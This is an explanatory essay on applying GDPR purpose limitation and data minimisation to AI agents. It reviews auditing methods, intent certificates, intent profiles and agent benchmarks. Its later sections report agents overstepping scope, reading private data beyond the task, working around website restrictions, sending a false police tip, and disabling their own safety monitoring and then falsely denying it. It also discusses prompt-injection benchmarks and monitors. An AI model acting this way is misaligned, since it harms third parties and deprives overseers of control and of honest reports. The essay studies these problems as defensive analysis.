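To check whether a doctor acted only for treatment, an auditor calculates every sequence of actions that an optimal plan for treatment could produce. If his logged actions don't match any of these sequences, he broke the rule. The auditor would therefore catch a doctor who sent a clear X-ray to his practice.

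If the X-ray was unclear, the log of the doctor's actions fits both the best plan for treatment and the best plan for making money. The auditor can then say only that the doctor behaved as an honest doctor would have. Tschantz and colleagues considered it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule.

If a rule forbids acting for profit, the auditor can clear the doctor when the log fits none of the best plans for making a profit, but a log that does fit one doesn't prove that the doctor broke the rule. The paper suggests that auditors concentrate on logs that fit a forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

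They also used the method to work out a rule in advance. A doctor with access to a regional database can spend spare time either reading the records of patients who might come in or studying, which helps every patient a little. If each patient had a 1% chance of being next, reading a record was justified only if it improved that patient's treatment nearly 100 times as much as studying would. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, it had to improve treatment nearly 10,000 times as much. A large hospital could conclude that doctors shouldn't read a patient's record unless they have reason to expect that patient.

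These calculations took seconds or minutes for two patients, but 45 minutes to 12 hours on a laptop for three. The number of states grows so quickly that, even with faster computers, a realistic model of a firm's customers, emails and possible replies would need drastic simplification.

### How people use the word

Tschantz and colleagues tested their definition against one they found implicit in earlier work, under which an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose. They paid online workers 50 cents each to judge a scenario in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allows sharing only for that patient's treatment.

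Each participant read four scenarios in random order. The case worker's only goal was either to treat the patient or to reduce costs, and the treatment either succeeded or failed. The researchers excluded 20 of the 207 people who completed the survey for getting at least two factual questions about the scenarios wrong. The table shows how many of the remaining 187 answered yes.

| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Did the case worker obey the policy? | Was the record shared for treatment? |
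|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 99% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 98% |
| Reduce costs | Succeeded | 24% | 23% |
| Reduce costs | Failed | 17% | 20% |

The goal made far more difference than the result, which is strong evidence against the rival definition. Some of the minority who excused the cost-cutting case worker reasoned that someone trying to treat the patient would have shared the record anyway, and an auditor can check something close to that.

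The scenarios mentioned the case worker's plan, which may have encouraged people to think in terms of plans. They also didn't compare a good plan with a better one, so the survey supports the idea that purpose depends on planning, but not the stricter claim that the plan must be the best available.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, had already acknowledged that this standard is too high for human beings. It could cast suspicion on an honest doctor who chose a slightly inferior treatment and clear someone who pursued a forbidden purpose incompetently.

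The same report describes a difficulty with mixed purposes. A man from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would rather drive, which is cheaper, but he can't drive to both in time, so he flies to both. The conference could refuse to pay for his flight to Washington because he would have driven there without the meeting. His employer could also refuse to pay for it because flying to Washington doesn't get him to New York. According to the report, the conference should probably pay, but the report's definition of purpose can't explain why.

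The same problem arises when an owner wants both to be paid and to keep her customers. The agent's best plan for achieving both aims may include steps that would not be in its best plan for either aim alone.

### Why the best plan can include an unnecessary intrusion

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 100 if an invoice is paid, and a reminder sent to the address on the invoice succeeds with probability 0.80. The expected reward from sending the reminder is then 80. If the agent first looks up the debtor online and tailors the message to what it finds, the probability rises to 0.82.

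| Plan | Value for getting paid | Value after subtracting an intrusion cost of 5 for the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reminder | 80 | 80 |
| Look up the debtor, then send the reminder | 82 | 77 |

Without an intrusion cost, the best plan includes the lookup, which isn't redundant because leaving it out would reduce the value from 82 to 80. Tschantz and colleagues treat a second medical opinion the same way. It is for the purpose of diagnosis if it improves the diagnosis, even if the doctor could have managed without it.

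These figures ignore discounting. The lookup delays the reminder by a step, so a discount factor below about 0.976 (80 divided by 82) would make the lookup not worth doing. But discounting penalizes delay, which has nothing to do with the debtor's privacy, and an agent can search the web in seconds.

The planning definition correctly classifies the lookup as being for the purpose of getting paid, but that doesn't by itself justify the lookup, because the legal necessity test also depends on how intrusive it is. Purpose alone therefore doesn't produce data minimisation. An intrusion penalty above 2 removes the lookup from the best plan, while a penalty of 1 leaves it in, with a plan value of 81. The instruction to get the invoices paid doesn't determine which penalty is right, because the intrusion affects the debtor and the reward measures only what the owner wants.

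Another approach is to accept a small loss. If the owner is content with any plan within 3 points of the best, the agent can choose the least intrusive of them. It will then send the reminder without the lookup. The owner no longer needs to put an exact number on intrusion, but still has to choose the margin and decide which plan intrudes least.

### Measuring how much data a purpose needs

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) applies such a margin to film recommendations. It replaces a vague purpose such as "improving user experience" with a measurable target, the quality of the recommendations.

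They proposed two definitions of minimisation. In both, the system receives the same number of ratings from each user, the smallest number that keeps the loss of quality within a margin. Global minimisation applies that margin to the average loss across users, while per-user minimisation applies it to each user's loss.

The main experiment used ratings from about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens. The algorithms had full data on 70% of the users. For each of the others, the algorithms received at most 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings and predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside.

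When the researchers kept only seven ratings per person, they withheld about 90% of the available data on those users. One algorithm's typical error rose only from 0.818 to 0.843 stars, on a scale from half a star to five. The error of the other algorithm, which finds people with similar tastes, rose from 0.915 to 1.013 if the seven ratings were chosen at random, but only to 0.966 if they were for the most widely rated films. The size of the error therefore depended on which ratings the system kept as well as how many.

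The average losses were small partly because most people give middling ratings, which are easy to predict, and because the algorithms could still learn from everyone else's complete data. Some individuals had substantial losses, and the researchers couldn't explain well who would be affected. They warned that members of minority groups might have to provide more data than others to get equally good recommendations.

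In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) dropped the requirement that every user provide the same amount of data. They looked for the smallest part of each user's history that kept recommendations at a chosen fraction of their original quality. One method starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item that matters least, stopping when any further removal would push quality below the target.

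Leysen and colleagues tested this on two sets of film ratings and one of music listening. Large reductions were possible without a significant loss of quality, and they were often proportionally larger for people with long histories. But the result depended on the algorithm, the target and the person's tastes, so they concluded that a universal standard of necessity is difficult to implement.

A firm could run a similar test on old invoices to see how many emails its agent has to read to find most complaints. The firm would then have evidence of what is necessary instead of a guess, but it would still have to decide what counts as success and how much loss to accept. Biega and colleagues recognised that their definitions might not reduce data collection if every piece of data improved the results.

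They also pointed out that a service can't measure what it loses by leaving data out unless it has those data. An agent would have to read the whole mailbox first. The firm can avoid some of this by testing on old cases and applying the resulting limit to new customers. The limit might still fail a customer whose complaint is somewhere unusual, just as some film viewers got poor recommendations even though the average was good.

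### Predicting the outcome of the compatibility test

None of these methods weighs the factors in Article 6(4). In her master's thesis at Tilburg University, *Purpose limitation under the GDPR*, Kostadinova investigated whether a computer could weigh them. She wanted to help controllers who must document why a new use is compatible but lack clear guidance on how to decide.

She gathered what a junior data protection specialist would study: the Working Party's 2013 opinion, guidance from national authorities, case law and academic work. She built a dataset from this material and trained several classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to predict whether a new use was compatible.

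Kostadinova called the results "highly promising" but concluded that no method could fully automate Article 6(4). Its terms are vague, and applying them depends on the circumstances and on judgement more than logic. She also described her approach as limited and in need of peer review.

Disputed cases are also a problem for a classifier, because it learns from answers that people have already given. The Working Party called some of its own examples borderline, and labelling those "compatible" or "incompatible" removes the uncertainty from the training data without resolving it. A firm could sensibly use a classifier to find new uses of data for a lawyer to review, but a prediction of "compatible" wouldn't supply the reasons an authority would expect to see.

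### What people still have to supply

Each method can apply a judgement consistently once someone has expressed it in a form a computer can use. The table shows what that would involve for the invoice agent.

| Method | What a person must supply | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose tree | The tree, the lists for each kind of data, and a reliable way to establish the purpose of a request | Whether "reminders" includes telephone calls |
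| Planning | The possible states and actions, their probabilities, the rewards and any intrusion cost | How much a lost customer counts against a paid invoice |
| Measured minimisation | A measure of success, an acceptable loss and data to test on | How many complaints the agent may miss |
| Classifier for Article 6(4) | Past cases with agreed answers, and a description of the new one | Whether using a delivery number to chase a debt was compatible |

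A purpose tree is probably the most practical of these for a small firm, because the owner can write one in an afternoon and understand why it blocks a request. The planning model needs dozens of numbers that the owner would mostly have to invent, and small changes to them can reverse the answer, as the lookup shows. A language model could fill in many of these numbers for each task, as some agent tools already do, but the owner would then have to check the language model's guesses about what she wants and what her customers would tolerate.

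## Holding a running agent to its purpose

Purpose trees and planning models need someone to define the purpose before the work starts. An AI agent often gets its purpose from a sentence its user has just typed. Recent systems derive limits from that sentence, or from documents describing the agent's purpose, and check each step against those limits while the agent works.

### A certificate for each request

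Most companies limit an agent as they limit other software, by giving it permission to use certain tools. A firm that sometimes wants its agent to export customer records has to give it an export tool, which the agent still has when the owner asks only for a summary. Zhu and Wang deal with this by issuing an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of what one request allows.

When a user types a request, a language model or a set of fixed rules interprets it. A gateway between the agent and the company's tools then issues a certificate, which includes:

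- the kinds of action the request calls for, such as reading, creating or deleting;
- the records it covers, such as those from the current month;
- limits on the effects, such as a ban on exports;
- how confident the system is in its interpretation;
- the most the agent may do without a review;
- an expiry time, which in one example is five minutes later.

The gateway hides every tool the certificate doesn't justify. If a user asks to see this period's records and a summary of any anomalies, the agent gets tools for reading but none for exporting. The agent could still misuse a tool it has, so the gateway also checks the content of each call. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to enter 2350, the gateway should reject the call or ask the user to clarify. For a step that fits the request but carries some risk, the gateway can save a draft, preview the effects or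 ask for confirmation, so its options go beyond proceeding, asking and refusing.

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. They don't prove that the agent will stay within what the user asked for, because that also depends on whether the system correctly interpreted the request and predicted what each tool would do. They add that a certificate doesn't prove what the user had in mind. It also doesn't prove that every later use of the retrieved data will respect the purpose. For example, a certificate could let the invoice agent read Anna Berg's file without controlling what the agent infers from it.

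Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway on 176 artificial tasks, 74 of them attacks or ambiguous requests. Without certificates, the gateway completed no unsafe actions, but in all 74 cases it either left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or accepted a step that didn't fit the request. With certificates they had written themselves, it never did either. The gateway can therefore enforce a correct certificate, at least on tasks like these.

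In a further 306 trials, three language models wrote the certificates and chose the actions. The system again completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which a tired reviewer might approve, in the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests. The other 108 trials used ordinary requests, and the system completed none outright. It produced a draft for review in 36, and most of the rest failed because the agent called a tool incorrectly. Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models without certificates, so the trials can't show how much of the safety came from the certificates rather than the gateway's other controls.

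The models were much better at recognising what kind of action a user wanted than at setting its limits. In a separate test, they identified the kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right records only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang calculated afterwards that stricter checks would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15.

"Get our overdue invoices paid" would probably be harder to turn into a certificate than the requests in these tests, because it doesn't name a customer, an amount or a method. A certificate that allowed emails to anyone would permit the message to Anna's business partner. To exclude him, the model writing the certificate would have to judge who is a proper recipient, which is what the purpose test was supposed to do.

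### A profile of the agent's job

A team at Microsoft proposed comparing an agent's behaviour with a lasting description of its job. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, call this description an Intent Profile and build it from three sources:

- organisational intent, meaning the company's policies, legal duties and security rules;
- role intent, meaning the responsibilities and limits of the job, including when to refer a case to someone else;
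- developer intent, meaning the instructions, tools and workflows that the developer built into the agent.

If the sources conflict, organisational intent takes precedence over role intent, and role intent over developer intent. A lower source can fill a gap that a higher one leaves, but it can't permit what the higher one prohibits. If the firm's policy is to discuss debts only with the debtor, the agent may not write to Anna's business partner, even if its developer gave it a tool for messaging every contact.

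A language model combines the sources into a profile that covers the agent's mission, its permitted tasks, its tools, the data it may use and the behaviour it must avoid. The company needs to repeat this only when the agent's configuration or the policies change.

The system judges the user's request against the profile and does not treat it as one of the sources, because the user may be mistaken, may want to use the agent for something else, or may be an attacker. Otherwise anyone who could type to the agent could give it a new purpose. An employee could ask the invoice agent what a colleague earns, and the request would become the reason for opening the payslips. Zhu and Wang's certificates might not prevent this, because they start from the user's request, and the agent might already have permission to open the payslips.

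But the profile can't replace the task purpose. "Collecting overdue invoices" describes the agent's job every day, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should write to Anna this morning. A firm could use a profile to reject requests that fall outside the agent's job, and certificates to limit how the agent carries out the requests that remain. In a small firm where the owner writes the policies and types the requests, the profile would mainly protect her from other people who can reach the agent.

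Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile helps a language model classify requests. Their benchmark has 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents. Each interaction is legitimate, innocently out of scope, a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent, or an attack. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 100% and fall when the model misses cases or raises false alarms.

| What the model received | Average over the four classes | Out-of-scope requests |
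|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 43% | 2% |
| The conversation, policies and agent configuration | 45% | 8% |
| The conversation and the profile | 79% | 76% |

The profile came from the policies and configuration, so the improvement came from organising that information. The model had previously considered most of the newly recognised out-of-scope requests legitimate. These requests matter most for purpose limitation because they are new uses proposed by people who mean no harm.

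The team also tested whether a profile helps detect successful attacks in more than 10,000 recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads. The profile-based monitor ranked a successful attack above a run without one 94.9% of the time. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, did so 90.9% of the time. But at the standard cut-off, 96% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, compared with 76% for the profile-based monitor. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

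Finally, the team used the profile to rewrite or block requests before they reached a simulated agent. The agent then fully refused 85% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 49% without protection and 67% with DataFilter, an existing filter. The share of legitimate requests that succeeded fell from 97% to 91% with the profile and to 90% with DataFilter. The profile therefore gave better protection with about the same loss of legitimate requests, though a firm might still object to losing six in every hundred.

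### Permission slips and outgoing data

An agent also deals with outside services, which can't see the company's certificates or profiles. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a digital permission slip that the user signs and the agent presents. The slip identifies the user and the agent, can describe the agent's goal and limits, and has an expiry date or can be cancelled. The service can check that it is genuine. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's bookings from an airline's website.

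South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as folders and tools. They would rely mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. Instructions in plain language are easier to write, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They consider such instructions too unreliable to use alone. They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules for the user to approve, but leave testing those translations to future work.

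Resource limits can keep the invoice agent out of the payroll folder. They help less once the agent is allowed to send email, because a reminder to Anna and a message to her business partner use the same tool. The owner would have to restrict the recipients as well.

Navaie's opinion piece *From Rights to Runtime* recommends a gate that checks personal data before an agent sends them to another service. The use must be compatible with the declared purpose, each piece of data must be necessary, and the data must be allowed to go to that service. If the agent is booking a hotel, for example, the gate lets through the city, dates and room type but removes the passport number. It blocks the transfer if there is no rule for that purpose and service, or if the agent includes any field that the rule doesn't mention.

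This would solve the problem of the travel agent that is about to send a passport number to four hotels to compare their prices. But Navaie's sample program has the same limits as a purpose tree, because it only looks up rules that a person has already written and accepts the declared purpose without checking it.

### How often agents overstep

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents keep to a purpose without such controls. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested data minimisation in agents that use websites, built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude. An agent passed if it used potentially sensitive information only when the task required it. The agents were prone to using unnecessary information, though adding privacy instructions reduced the problem. Watching agents carry out whole tasks gave a more realistic picture than asking the models about privacy.

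Cao, Zeng and colleagues built a much larger test in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that isn't permitted. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a contact whose details are already in the conversation. The agent could simply write it, but it queries the contact's private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

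The benchmark labels each possible overstep by the reason it is wrong. Two of the labels, purpose limitation and data minimisation, come from the GDPR. The others cover breaking an explicit ban and taking a risky step that a reasonable professional would have confirmed first.

Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. The Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished at least 90% of their tasks but overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models overstepped in fewer than 18% of runs, but they finished far fewer tasks and so had fewer chances to overstep. The most common problem was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Expanding the task or carrying on for too long tended to happen later, so a check at the start would miss many of these oversteps.

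Most of the oversteps seem to have been avoidable, because on 86% of the tasks at least one run finished without any. But when a person checked 20 of the tasks, only 70% had a workable permitted route, which raises some doubt about the tasks' quality.

Cao and colleagues also had a language model match the possible oversteps to laws in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. The GDPR's rule on data minimisation was the most frequent match for all 13 models. The matches don't prove that anyone broke the law, but they give a rough idea of how far data protection and cybersecurity law reaches, because the language model found a binding provision for 99% of the possible oversteps involving data and only 35% of those involving tools.

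*ScopeBench* (2026) tests what agents do when they can't succeed within the rules. In each of its 30 security tasks, the goal lies outside the boundary the user set, so an agent that respects the boundary has to fail. Agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

The table compares these results with those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Could the agent succeed within its limits? | Runs with an overstep |
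|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 286, based on 44 real cases | Yes | 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and setup |
| Cao and colleagues | 648, each with a tempting shortcut | Usually | 2.9% to 60.5%, depending on the model |
| *ScopeBench* | 30 security tasks | No | 13% to 66%, depending on the model |

None of these figures estimates how often agents overstep in everyday use. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test because every task offers a temptation to overstep. Agents seem more likely to overstep when they can't complete the task within their limits, but this comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks used different models and definitions.

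The evidence on whether more capable models overstep more is mixed. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the models that finished the most tasks usually overstepped more. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between finishing tasks and overstepping, but three of their four models finished about 95% of tasks, which left little variation to compare. Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. The models overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

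In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues' agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. A system that detects only attacks would therefore miss many of the cases that a purpose test is meant to catch.

Reducing oversteps often made agents less useful. Cao and colleagues tried a framework in which the agent plans before acting, and one model's rate of oversteps fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within limits, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%. *GapLeak* (2026) found that telling web agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced the disclosure of private data, and also lowered their success rate. The agents could still reach the sensitive sources, and searched them when they lacked a piece of information. Removing access an agent doesn't need is therefore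 safer than telling the agent not to use it.

The wording of a test can also affect its result. *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that if researchers write the permitted scope into the prompt, the agent only has to match its actions to the text. Agents might be worse at staying within scope in real work, where users rarely spell it out.

### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, requires an agent to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy" (September 2025 revision). The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects (such as spending money or exposing private data) are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. The scope must also include a time or condition after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the scope is unclear, the agent should ask before going further.

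This resembles purpose specification with an expiry date added. But someone has to agree on the scope first, and an owner who types "get our overdue invoices paid" hasn't discussed side effects. The agent would have to propose a scope, for example by asking whether it may offer discounts or contact anyone other than the debtor.

Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a report in THE Journal, the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That requirement directly addresses the situation in ScopeBench. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

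*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, describes a method in which a model writes its own training exercises from a document about how it should behave. One of the versions of that document they studied, adapted from earlier research, requires an agent to recheck at each later step whether it is still within its limits, and not to assume that the original permission covers everything that follows. It also forbids using information from one task in another without permission, which is very close to purpose limitation. Finally, it forbids anything the agent's principals "would prohibit if asked", which is much like asking whether they would grant permission afresh.

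The rule about rechecking suits Cao and colleagues' finding that new kinds of overstep appear late in a run. For instance, if the invoice agent has permission to email Anna a reminder, it would have to check again before sending her another one every Monday.

It isn't clear how much the rule helps. The main training document in the SIGMA study explained the reasons for its principles, and documents that did this worked better than lists of rules. Training greatly reduced behaviour such as blackmail in simulated offices, but the tests didn't measure whether agents stayed within the scope of an ordinary task.

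The three documents cover different parts of the problem. OpenAI's rule is the most useful before work starts, the recheck matters during the work, and Microsoft's rule applies when the agent can't finish without overstepping. All three rely on the agent to recognise where its limits are, which the benchmarks suggest it often fails to do.

### The oversteps disclosed in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

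A purpose test would probably have flagged most of these steps. A restriction is good evidence of what the principal doesn't want, so whoever set it would be unlikely to agree to a workaround. But an agent trying to finish an evaluation could describe the workaround as part of the evaluation. Claude's usual response to a restriction was to look for another way forward, so there is little reason to expect it would have applied the test strictly to itself.

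In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a report in Fortune.

This step fails almost every part of the test. It is hard to think of an evaluation whose purpose would require giving real detectives false information, and the consequences could have been serious if they had believed it. But the test depends on how well the agent understands what its step will do. If the agent had thought the website was part of a simulation, it could still have reached the wrong answer, because it would have concluded that nobody could be harmed.

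Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension limits the agent's resources, as South and colleagues recommend, and works whether or not the agent understands its purpose.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a report by ABC News. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

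A purpose test should flag these steps easily. Weakening the monitoring has no close link to a routine task, and OpenAI would hardly have agreed to it if the agents had asked. But the agents had already misread their instructions as permission, so they might have made the same mistake when applying the test. A separate system would have been more likely to apply it correctly. In Zhu and Wang's design, for example, a gateway hides administrative tools unless the user's request explicitly calls for them, although this works only if the agent can't bypass the gateway to reach them.

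The false denial is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its purpose. If the invoice agent reported that it had only sent reminders, the owner would need a record of its messages that the agent couldn't alter.

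## Where purpose tests fail for open-ended tasks

Suppose the firm's owner replaces her agent's goal, "get our overdue invoices paid", with "improve our cash flow", and later with "grow the business". The agent can start work on any of these, but with each change the legal tests help it answer fewer questions about what the goal permits.

| Question | "Get our overdue invoices paid" | "Improve our cash flow" | "Grow the business" |
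|---|---|---|---|
| Which records are relevant? | Unpaid invoices and emails about them | Also suppliers' bills, stock and wages | Possibly all of them |
| Which steps lack a close link to the task? | Hiring, advertising, reading payslips | Few | Almost none |
| What must a less intrusive step achieve? | The same invoice paid | The same amount of cash, from any source | Nobody can say |
| When does the agent's access end? | When the customers have paid | At no clear point | Never |
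| May it tell Anna Berg's business partner about her debt? | No | No | No |

The last answer stays the same because it depends on Anna's rights, which the owner can't change by wanting something bigger. Much of data protection law works the same way. Anna gave the firm her details to have her heating maintained, so the firm must still compare any new use of them with that purpose, whatever the owner has told the agent.

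The task purpose is less stable because the owner's latest instruction sets it. A broader instruction therefore weakens the tests most where they apply only by analogy, which is to steps that involve the firm's money, contracts and reputation.

### When the task is to find out what to do

An owner who asks for growth wants the agent to work out how to achieve it. The agent might discover that landlords with several buildings are the firm's best prospects, or that the firm should stop selling spare parts. Nobody could have specified "sell maintenance contracts to landlords" as the purpose before the agent studied the sales.

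Minssen, writing with Mark Fenwick and Paulius Jurcys in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026), argues that this makes purpose limitation "functionally obsolete". A version published a month earlier in the National Law Review, *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws*, gives the example of a company that tells an agent to "map regional market sentiment". The agent chooses which websites and forums to read as it goes, so the company can't know beforehand whether it will collect personal data.

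The best legal reply is that a controller must specify its aim but doesn't have to know how it will achieve it. The company could say, without listing the forums, that it wants to measure opinions about heating prices in one region and publish only totals. The GDPR's preamble also recognizes that scientists often can't fully identify their purpose when they collect data, and lets people consent to an area of research. The German census judgment made a similar allowance for statistics.

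This reply works if the method is the only unknown. An agent asked to "find out why we lost twelve customers last year" has a definite question and will know when it has answered it, even though nobody can list the relevant records in advance. If the agent is told to "grow the business", the question is undefined too.

The allowances for research don't help the firm much either, because they rest largely on the public benefits of research. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier similarly argue that the justification for broad consent in medical research doesn't extend to companies that reuse the resulting data or models for private gain. The owner could specify the purpose of an initial investigation, but not yet what the agent should do with the results.

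### When almost every step is related

According to National Law Review, some defenders of the present law would let a company declare a broad objective for its agent at the outset. Such a purpose would exclude very little. If the objective is growth, reading payslips could show which employees deserve a bigger role in sales, and borrowing €50,000 could pay for a second van, so both steps have a logical connection to it. Company founders once achieved similar breadth by listing so many objects that almost any business fell within them.

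An experiment by Anthropic in 2025 shows how few actions a close-link test can rule out. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the company told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. Later models did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

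Buying stock and offering discounts are normal parts of running a shop, and even the fish were stock, so a close-link test would have allowed most of these steps. Claude was pursuing the right purpose with poor judgement, which a purpose test does little to prevent.

A purpose like "grow the business" would probably fail data protection law's requirement of specificity, as "marketing purposes" usually does. In *Digi*, the CJEU also looked beyond the overall purpose to what a particular use of data was for. On that approach, the agent would have to describe the payslip search as an assessment of the staff, and the firm would have to justify that separately.

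An authority can enforce purpose limitation after the fact, but an agent can't use it to choose its next step until somebody divides the broad purpose into acceptable smaller ones. For an open-ended task, the agent would usually propose that division itself.

Automated checks have the same weakness. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for a customer service agent. Its policy assigns each tool to a declared purpose and lists the data necessary for that purpose, so the agent can use an email address and order number to arrange a refund. The test cases include an attempt at "purpose laundering", in which data for customer support are used for analytics, which the policy does not declare as a purpose. If the company had declared "business growth" as a purpose and assigned every tool to it, the monitor would have had no undeclared purpose to detect.

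*Mind The Gap* treats an agent's instructions and tools as the agent's limits, but they don't narrow the purpose if the instruction is to grow the business and the tools give access to every account.

### When a bigger goal makes more steps necessary

The necessity test identifies the least intrusive way to achieve a goal, so its result depends on how much the owner wants. Suppose the agent has three plans for raising cash this month, each rated for how far it intrudes on customers.

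| Plan | Expected cash | Intrusion, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Email reminders | €8,000 | 1 |
| Email reminders and telephone calls | €10,000 | 3 |
| Reminders, calls and an analysis of every customer's purchases | €11,000 | 8 |

If the owner needs €8,000, reminders are enough. If she needs €10,000, the calls become necessary, and at €11,000 so does the analysis. Whatever the figures, the same plans or fewer will meet a higher target, so the least intrusive of them will be at least as intrusive as before.

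The goal "Improve our cash flow" is worse than any of these targets because it has no upper limit, so any intrusion that brings in another euro could count as necessary.

The law addresses this through proportionality, which requires the intrusion to be in proportion to the importance of the aim. An owner who doubles a sales target doesn't make it more important to customers. The CJEU applied a limit of this kind to Meta's targeted advertising.

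This is probably the strongest of the legal replies, because it sets a limit that the owner can't raise by being more ambitious. But it limits only what the firm may do to other people. If the agent spends the firm's whole reserve on advertising, it might not intrude on anyone, and the spending could well be necessary for the growth the owner asked for, so she needs a budget to prevent it.

Proportionality also lets some goals justify more than others. The German court lets the police do things to prevent a kidnapping that they may not do to recover a bicycle. An agent looking for a treatment for a serious disease could reasonably claim more latitude than one selling boilers, but somebody would have to judge whether its work was likely enough to succeed. The agent is badly placed to judge this, since overestimating its chances would give it more freedom.

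### When small changes add up

An agent that works for months can move far from its task without making a large jump. Suppose the invoice agent takes the seven steps below. Each step has a relatedness of 0.9 to the one before, on a scale where 1 means an identical purpose, and multiplying these figures gives the relatedness to the original task.

| Step | Relatedness to collecting overdue invoices |
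|---|---|
| 1. Study when late payers usually settle | 0.90 |
| 2. Predict which customers will pay late next | 0.81 |
| 3. Give every customer a credit score | 0.73 |
| 4. Set payment terms according to the scores | 0.66 |
| 5. Buy outside data to improve the scores | 0.59 |
| 6. Train a model that can score people who aren't customers | 0.53 |
| 7. Sell the model to other local firms | 0.48 |

An agent that requires a relatedness of at least 0.8 will approve all seven steps if it compares each one with the previous step, but it will stop at the credit scores if it compares each one with the original task.

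The figures are only illustrative. Nobody has a reliable scale for relatedness, and relatedness doesn't have to multiply like this in practice, since a later step can bring the agent back towards its task. But the example shows why the starting point for the comparison matters more than the exact threshold.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR rightly compares a new use of data with the purpose for which the controller collected it, not with the most recent use. This comparison works well if the original purpose is narrow. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Navaie imagines a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a Dr Rossi. The agent reads recent messages for context and sends the doctor's last one to an outside service for a summary. It then notices a hospital discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels it "endocrinology" to help sort later mail.

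Each step makes some sense given the one before, but the label doesn't help schedule an appointment. It also creates new health data, which need special justification. An agent could notice these problems if it kept the original request in view, but might miss them if it had come to treat organising the mailbox as its job.

Comparing a new use with the original purpose helps much less if that purpose was "grow the business", because selling a credit-scoring model and collecting a debt are about equally related to growth. The law's protection against gradual drift therefore depends on the original purpose being specific.

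Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that the purpose limit weakens when data pass through several stages, because a later use only has to be compatible with the original purpose. They add that assessments tend to neglect what later users might do. If the scoring model in step six contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict its sale at all, although the regulation applies again when a buyer uses the model to score somebody.

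### Attaching a purpose to a trained model

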